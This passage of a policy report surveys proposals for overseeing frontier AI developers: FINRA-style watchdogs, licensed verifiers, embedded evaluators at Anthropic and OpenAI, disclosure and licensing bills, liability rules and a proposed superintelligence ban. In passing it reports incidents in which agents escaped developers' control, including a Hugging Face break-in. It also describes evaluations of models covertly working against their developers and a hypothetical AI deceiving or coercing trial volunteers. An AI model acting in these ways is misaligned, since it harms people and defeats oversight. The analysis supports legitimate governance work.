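Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces securities laws that Congress passed and the SEC oversees its work. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. AI has no comparable body of federal law, and the SEC has no particular skill in evaluating models. If the supervising agency cannot judge the watchdog's tests, the plan leaves that agency with the shortage of expertise.

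FINRA's record is also disputed. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found "little evidence" that FINRA could police brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. The SEC, a government agency with subpoena power, missed it too, so the case is weak evidence against self-regulation in particular.

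*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts the FINRA model as reasonable but raises five unresolved questions about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. Its writers include former AI chiefs of the NSA and NIST.

On independence, they compare industry funding to the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, whereas a developer could not choose its watchdog if a single body collected a compulsory levy. The Gujarat experiment also paid auditors from a central fund, and their honesty improved.

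The greater danger in AI is probably that so few firms would pay the levy. No single brokerage provides much of FINRA's budget, but if five developers split the cost of a $100 million body equally, each would pay $20 million. During the voluntary stage, any of them could remove a fifth of the body's income by leaving. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members, which helps, but the Council proposal warns that public members' interests can change over time. It would use only non-industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and let developers pay for shared testing equipment.

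A body with early access to every leading model would face national security problems that FINRA never had to solve. It would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. Some of the most serious capabilities might go unexamined without intelligence agencies, but if the agencies took control, the public might learn almost nothing.

The EU or Japan may not accept safety certificates from a watchdog that American companies fund. In the United States, people who worry about jobs or privacy may not trust the watchdog if it tests only for hacking and weapons. It also can't be independent if developers decide what it sees, as they do now for CAISI. And it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as everyone else, though with more money to offer.

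The measurement question is the hardest, because no institutional design can answer it. Benchmarks become too easy, results are uncertain, and a certificate can become outdated when the developer changes the model. Hassabis's plan for frequent new tests would help with benchmarks becoming too easy. But a mandatory pass mark needs a defensible limit on how much danger is acceptable, and research on rushed drug approvals suggests that a fixed 30-day deadline encourages reviewers to decide before they have one.

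### Licensed verifiers and regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that governments create a market for regulation. Legislators would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve those outcomes. Every company in the industry would have to buy the services of a licensed private regulator and follow its rules. The government would check the results and revoke the licence of any private regulator whose results were bad.

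In theory, elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question, while specialists at private regulators would write the technical rules and could revise them quickly. AI firms would pay most of the cost, and the government would need only enough experts to check the private regulators.

The scheme depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. Car crashes are common enough to count, but AI catastrophes are not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two private regulators each oversee five developers. Under the careful regulator, each developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and under the lax one it has a 2 percent chance. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is

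careful: 0.99<sup>25</sup> = 78 percent

lax: 0.98<sup>25</sup> = 60 percent.

Both regulators would probably have a perfect record after five years, even though one allowed twice as much risk as the other. A developer might prefer the laxer one because it was cheaper or quicker, which is the same problem that arose with credit-rating agencies.

The government could count smaller failures instead. Totals as large as the 80 or more that OpenAI admitted to California would reveal a difference between two regulators fairly soon. But firms would have a reason to report fewer failures, so somebody would have to check the count.

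The Great American AI Act adopts only part of the idea of private regulators. CAISI would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", and frontier developers would have to employ one. According to Transformer, developers would not have to follow its recommendations, so these organisations would be auditors rather than regulators. California's new certification system is even weaker, because developers can choose not to use it. Both could still increase the supply of trained auditors, which any stricter system would need.

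### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The Hugging Face break-in happened during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Much of the risk also depends on a firm's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators whose staff work inside a developer with continuing access. They could examine models during development as well as the firm's procedures.

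METR had tried less ambitious arrangements earlier in the year. In February and March it examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and companies could withdraw without a public announcement. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI for METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

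On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

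METR began working at Anthropic in August to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, computing power and how employees used AI. METR published its main findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

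METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, based on a combined index of benchmarks (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

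Public readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For this report, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October, so it is too early to tell how much the newer terms will let METR publish.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. On 4 December Pip White (2026), who heads the company's business in Britain and Ireland, refused to provide the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Elected legislators therefore could not see evidence that a private nonprofit had examined for three months.

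Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has a small staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. An accountant with similar personal ties to a client would often have to step aside. These are good objections to treating METR as a regulator, but METR has since shown some independence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this finding even though it was awkward for the company.

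METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's other evaluators, who have less access and more limited rights to publish, include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, or 40 times CAISI's appropriation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it also has a reason to want leading models to look safe.

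### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get employee-like access to OpenAI as well. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is more limited. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays, and the terms vary between the four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Particular terms | What it will publish |
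|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Findings as the work proceeds |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and probably its monitoring systems | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access | Its assessments |
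| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December | One report, covering released models only |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is unusually frank about the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they can see more than the original agreement allows. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house, but it cannot publish results about that model. The full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and workspace, but no other compensation.

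OpenAI also restricts conversations with its staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before discussing anything substantial with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help assessors find their blind spots, and complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

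Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine. Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often, though readers still wouldn't know what the missing evidence would have shown.

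In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the assessors are well chosen and the projects are valuable, but that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He considers Goodfire's role close to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which could be a sign of Goodfire's independence or of how close the two companies are.

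The trials show that evaluators can learn more inside a company than outside it, but they are too recent to show whether embedded assessors make a developer more careful. What the evaluators learn mostly stays with them and the developer, so the government's technical capacity increases only if officials can obtain the evidence or hire people who have learned from it.

### How the designs compare

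| Design | Skilled people | Money and computing power | Access to models | Legal authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI under the House bill | About 44 | Up to $20 million a year | Voluntary | None over developers | Good from industry, doubtful from the White House |
| CAISI under the Great American AI Act | About 220 | Up to $100 million a year | Voluntary, with licensed auditors inside firms | Licensing auditors | Much the same |
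| New expert agency | Depends on its pay scale | Probably hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Compulsory, if Congress provides for it | Potentially the strongest | Depends on how easily a president can remove its leaders |
| FINRA-style watchdog | Can pay market salaries | Mostly from developers | Voluntary at first | Needs a new law to be compulsory | Doubtful with so few firms paying |
| Licensed verifiers | Few at present | Fees from developers | By contract with each developer | Only through the government's licence | Weak if developers choose their own |
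| Embedded assessors | Strong but very few | Outside funding, with computing from developers | Deep, but the developer can end it | None | Mixed |

Only a new agency could be strong on all five, and it would take the longest to build. Combining the other designs is easier than choosing between them. For example, a FINRA-style body could recruit people CAISI can't afford, but the government would still need its own experts to check that body's work.

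Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Those examiners work for the government and do not need the bank's permission to stay. Congress could copy the bank arrangement more closely by requiring frontier developers to admit public examiners too. Placing six at each of five developers would take 30 people, about as many as CAISI can afford today but only about a seventh of the staff that $100 million would pay for.

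## Proposals to make AI firms more answerable

If a public examiner found a dangerous model at an AI developer, someone would still need legal authority to act on the finding. Legislators and campaigners have proposed laws that would make developers report more, ask permission, pay for the risks they create, or stop some kinds of work. Other proposals would change whom a developer's directors answer to.

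### Reporting how AI builds AI

Officials know least about the models firms use only in-house, and the most important in-house use may be building the next model. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants developers to disclose this use to the government.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that AI developers report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and again within four business days of any material change. The proposal borrows from the rules for listed companies, which file accounts every quarter and report major events within days.

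Developers would have to report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI working autonomously, or the share of the AI's output that a human reviewed. They could add their own estimates of how much human labour the AI replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report whether their supervisors can still step in before the AI's changes take effect, and whether the AI produces too much output for anyone to check properly.

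ARI argues that nobody outside the firms can tell whether automated research will keep accelerating or stall. Under its plan, American officials would be entitled to the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. The public would see only summaries of the material on safety and oversight. A developer could be penalized for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone, so it would have less reason to hide bad news.

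Congress has mostly considered more conventional disclosure. Legisletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* summarises a House bill, H.R. 8094, that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require developers of the largest models to publish their training data sources, safety test results and known risks. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported a Senate measure in September that the FTC would also enforce. The House bill covers models with more than 10 million monthly users, so it would mostly add to what outsiders know about models they can already test.

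A regulator needs little technical skill to receive these reports, but more to interpret them. An accountant could check that a developer's figures match its computer logs, but it would take someone who has done AI research to notice that the developer had reclassified its most autonomous work as something else.

Developers' most serious objection is probably that a government office holding every leading developer's research statistics could leak them to rivals and would attract spies. In response, ARI proposes exempting the filings from public records law and storing them securely, which would protect them better from rivals than from foreign intelligence services.

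Firms might also object that forced disclosure violates their right to free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, because it forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. Figures on computing are much closer to ordinary financial reporting. ARI's separate requirement that developers explain why their safety tests are sufficient might be easier to challenge, because such an explanation is partly opinion.

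### Asking permission

Requiring a licence or government approval would stop a developer from releasing a model that testers consider dangerous, which disclosure alone does not do. The mildest version of such a requirement relies on the government's purchasing power. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) suggested making federal contracts conditional on evaluation before release, so a firm could refuse evaluation if it was willing to lose the government as a customer.

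A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would require developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A year of defiance would cost at least $365 million, which is a far stronger deterrent than a single $1 million penalty under SB 53. However, developers would have to take part in the tests, not pass them, and the bill leaves the permanent rules for later. Officials would have 360 days to recommend those rules, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Nationalisation is among the options the programme would study.

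The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a licensing system alongside its bans. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and would need its final approval before public release. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would also need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

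ARI would rather let the government stop AI developers than require them to get permission in advance. Under its proposal, senior officials could halt a model's development, in-house use or release, or recall it from service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The choice between these designs determines who is harmed when the office is short of staff. If developers need approval before release, a backlog delays their products, and they will lobby for more examiners or for a deadline that forces quick approval. If officials must issue an order to stop a release, a backlog means that models come out unexamined, and nobody may notice. An office the size of CAISI would probably struggle under either design, but the shortage would be easier to see under licensing.

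Every version of these proposals needs a rule for which models it covers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|
| H.R. 8094, on disclosure | Models with more than 10 million monthly users |
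| ARI's blueprint | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year |
| S. 2938, on evaluation | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | Systems trained on 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence, and any system with one of six warning traits |

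ARI's spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which the state laws mostly exempt. ARI also wants the regulator to review the computing threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. That would be a better rule, but officials would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it.

Approval also favours large firms. If an evaluation cost a developer $10 million (an invented figure), that would be 10 percent of the yearly training budget for a firm at ARI's threshold and 0.1 percent for a firm that spends $10 billion. The government could pay for the tests, or exempt small developers and accept that one of them might train a dangerous model.

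President Trump objects on the grounds of competition with China. He told the United Nations in September, according to Roll Call, that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". But the British and American institutes estimated that the leading Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly four to eight months. A 30-day review would use up a modest part of that lead, and the developer could keep working on its next model during the review. An open-ended pause is harder to defend against this objection, because it could use up the whole lead within a year.

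### Paying for the risk

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for harm its model caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting. Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would move partway toward strict liability by classifying AI systems as products and letting individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers and the companies that deploy their models.

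Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide how much care a frontier developer should take, which is the question they are worst placed to answer, and no agency would have to write a safety standard. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company using it.

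Strict liability also does nothing about the judgment-proof problem, and can make it worse. In the earlier invented example, a developer has $50 billion of assets and a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save the developer $0.5 billion a year under negligence law but only $0.25 billion under strict liability, so strict liability gives it even less reason to take the precaution.

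In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because no court can collect full damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves no courts. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They can recover their losses. But the case is also evidence that the developer released a system it did not control, and a system with the same flaw might have waited until it could do far more damage. Weil would let the court add punitive damages for that risk, even if nobody at the company had been malicious or reckless.

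In a simplified form, the punitive damages in each case would be

*p*(*L* − *y*) / *n*,

where *p* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *L* is the damage it would do, *y* is what the developer could actually pay, and *n* is the number of smaller cases the developer can expect to lose in a year. If the developer above expects to lose three, each costs it

0.01 × ($500 billion − $50 billion) / 3 = $1.5 billion.

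The developer's expected losses are now $4.5 billion a year from punitive damages and $0.5 billion from the catastrophe itself, which together equal the $5 billion of expected harm to society. If the $1 billion precaution halves both the smaller accidents and the risk of catastrophe, it saves the developer $2.5 billion, so the developer buys it.

This works only if the same precautions prevent both visible accidents and the catastrophe. A developer might find a cheap way to halve the visible accidents without fixing the underlying flaw. It would save $2.25 billion a year, but the catastrophe would be just as likely. A developer would also owe no damages for near misses that hurt nobody, unless someone had grounds to sue, and most of the at least 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents have not led to a lawsuit.

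The calculation moves the need for expertise from regulators to courts. If one expert witness puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent, the award could be $1.5 billion or $150 million, and a jury has no accident record to help it choose. Defenders of the calculation can fairly reply that a regulator setting a safety standard makes the same guess less openly, and that even the lower award is better than charging nothing.

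The constitutional objection may be harder to overcome. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards will be valid if they are ten or more times the victim's compensation. If the people in the clinical trial lost $10 million between them, that suggests a ceiling of around $90 million. Courts have sometimes counted the harm a defendant could have caused as well as the harm it did cause, which might raise the limit. Legislators could also turn the charge into a civil penalty payable to the state, but officials would then need the expertise to work out the amount, which Weil's proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

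Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for the risk every year, whether or not anyone sued. An insurer covering the whole $500 billion would charge at least $5 billion a year. It could halve the premium if it could verify that the developer had taken the precaution. Lorica doubts that insurers can price risks with so little historical data, though he thinks independent testing could help them.

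No private insurer could pay a $500 billion claim. In the American nuclear industry, each reactor site must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and after a worse accident all reactor operators must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to monitor one another, and AI developers might do the same if they had to share the cost of accidents. But insurance on this scale is better suited to large accidents than to catastrophes, because $16 billion is only about 3 percent of a $500 billion loss and the nuclear law limits operators' liability beyond that amount.

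Strict liability and insurance would both be expensive for small firms. This objection is weaker than it is against licences, because insurers can base premiums on how dangerous a model is, so a start-up with a harmless product should pay little. A start-up that cannot afford to insure a dangerous model is passing the risk to everyone else.

### Changing whom directors answer to

The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests, but the public cannot force them to. Delaware could let its attorney general sue when directors neglect the company's stated mission, as California and Delaware can already do under their agreements with OpenAI. The attorney general would need lawyers for most of these cases, and engineers too when the dispute was about whether a model was safe.

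A state acting alone would risk losing companies, since a firm that dislikes Delaware's rules can move its legal home to Nevada or Texas. Federal charters would solve this problem. In 2018 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring one for every American company with more than $1 billion in revenue. Directors would have had to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders, and employees would have elected 40 percent of the board. State attorneys general could have requested the revocation of a company's charter if it repeatedly broke the law. Congress did not pass the bill. Sanders and Casar's bill would apply a similar charter to AI developers only.

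Congress could also put public representatives on developers' boards, where they could see internal papers and question executives without a subpoena. But the precedents are discouraging. From 1864 the government appointed five directors of the Union Pacific Railroad, which it was subsidising, and they failed to prevent one of the worst frauds of the nineteenth century, in which insiders overpaid their own construction company. A lone public director of an AI firm could be outvoted in the same way, and would depend on the firm's staff to explain the technology unless the government provided its own experts.

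In June, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, announced a bill that would go further by giving the public half of the largest AI companies. The public's influence would depend on the voting rights attached to its shares. Amazon and Google, for example, own shares in Anthropic that carry almost no votes. As an owner, the public would also profit from rushed releases, which could give it a financial reason to tolerate them.

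A president could use any government appointment against firms he disliked, and the removal of CAISI's director in April makes this a realistic worry. Fixed terms and a bipartisan appointment process would reduce the risk. Leaving enforcement to attorneys general, who have to convince a judge, seems safer.

### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It rests on the view that no amount of disclosure or liability can make some systems safe enough to build. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on advanced AI until the new department had staff and rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, also proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils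 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the bill's supporters.

The definition of superintelligence changed during September. The summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. According to Stan, the bill covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The change matters because today's models arguably already meet the earlier definition. Under the newer wording, someone must still decide which domains count and which humans to compare the system with.

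The ban on systems with warning traits is much broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill, which defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The definition lists six, including a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify its own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them.

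Sanders and Casar said in September that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use. Someone who had downloaded a capable Chinese model might be breaking the law by possessing it, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations, according to Reason. The sponsors could answer that a pause is meant to stop current development, but that justifies the pause better than it justifies a permanent ban on such a loosely defined set of traits.

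Casar has since proposed a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In early November he posted "Ban RSI". He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the broader bill. According to Reason, the term appears only once in that bill and is not defined.

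Lorica asks whether such a ban would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training system, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result. He distinguishes an AI that makes one limited improvement from an AI that improves the process for making further improvements. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology is working on the same boundary in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. A workable rule might prohibit developers from using AI-designed changes that no human has properly reviewed. ARI's reporting scheme would supply the figures needed to check compliance, so the disclosure law may have to come first.

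Enforcing most of this ban would take more technical skill than any other proposal. The pause is the exception, because it depends on computing power. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about a month to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Inspectors could find many clusters of that size from chip purchases and electricity use. To enforce the ban on traits, officials would have to test models for deception or research ability, which the best evaluators still find difficult. To enforce the ban on self-improvement, they would also have to monitor how a developer's staff and models work together day to day.

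The usual objection is again China, and it is most serious here. Under the bill, the new department would have to seek international agreements, and Sanders has urged Trump to work with President Xi on a ban. But the bill's American prohibitions would start without waiting for an agreement. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Casar replied to industry critics that no other industry sets its own level of risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address what happens if only American developers stop.

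### After the November elections

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. Any bill still pending when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. One of these is Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July that would set up federal oversight of how firms develop and deploy frontier AI.

The next Congress should be more receptive to such proposals. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives the Democrats 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to their 44, with a few results outstanding. The law firm expects hearings and subpoenas on how companies test their models and on whether CAISI is still independent. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes that the two chambers form a single committee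 to deal with automated AI research.

Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over about five Republicans. Trump, who told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could veto the bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which on the present count means at least 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. A disclosure law looks most likely to pass, since the leading developers already accept outside assessment in principle and the states have similar rules. Lorica expects the more ambitious ideas to have trouble passing, but thinks some could become loyalty tests in the Democrats' 2028 presidential primary.

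Congress can investigate without the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale is already advising companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that their promises match what they tell legislators and state attorneys general.
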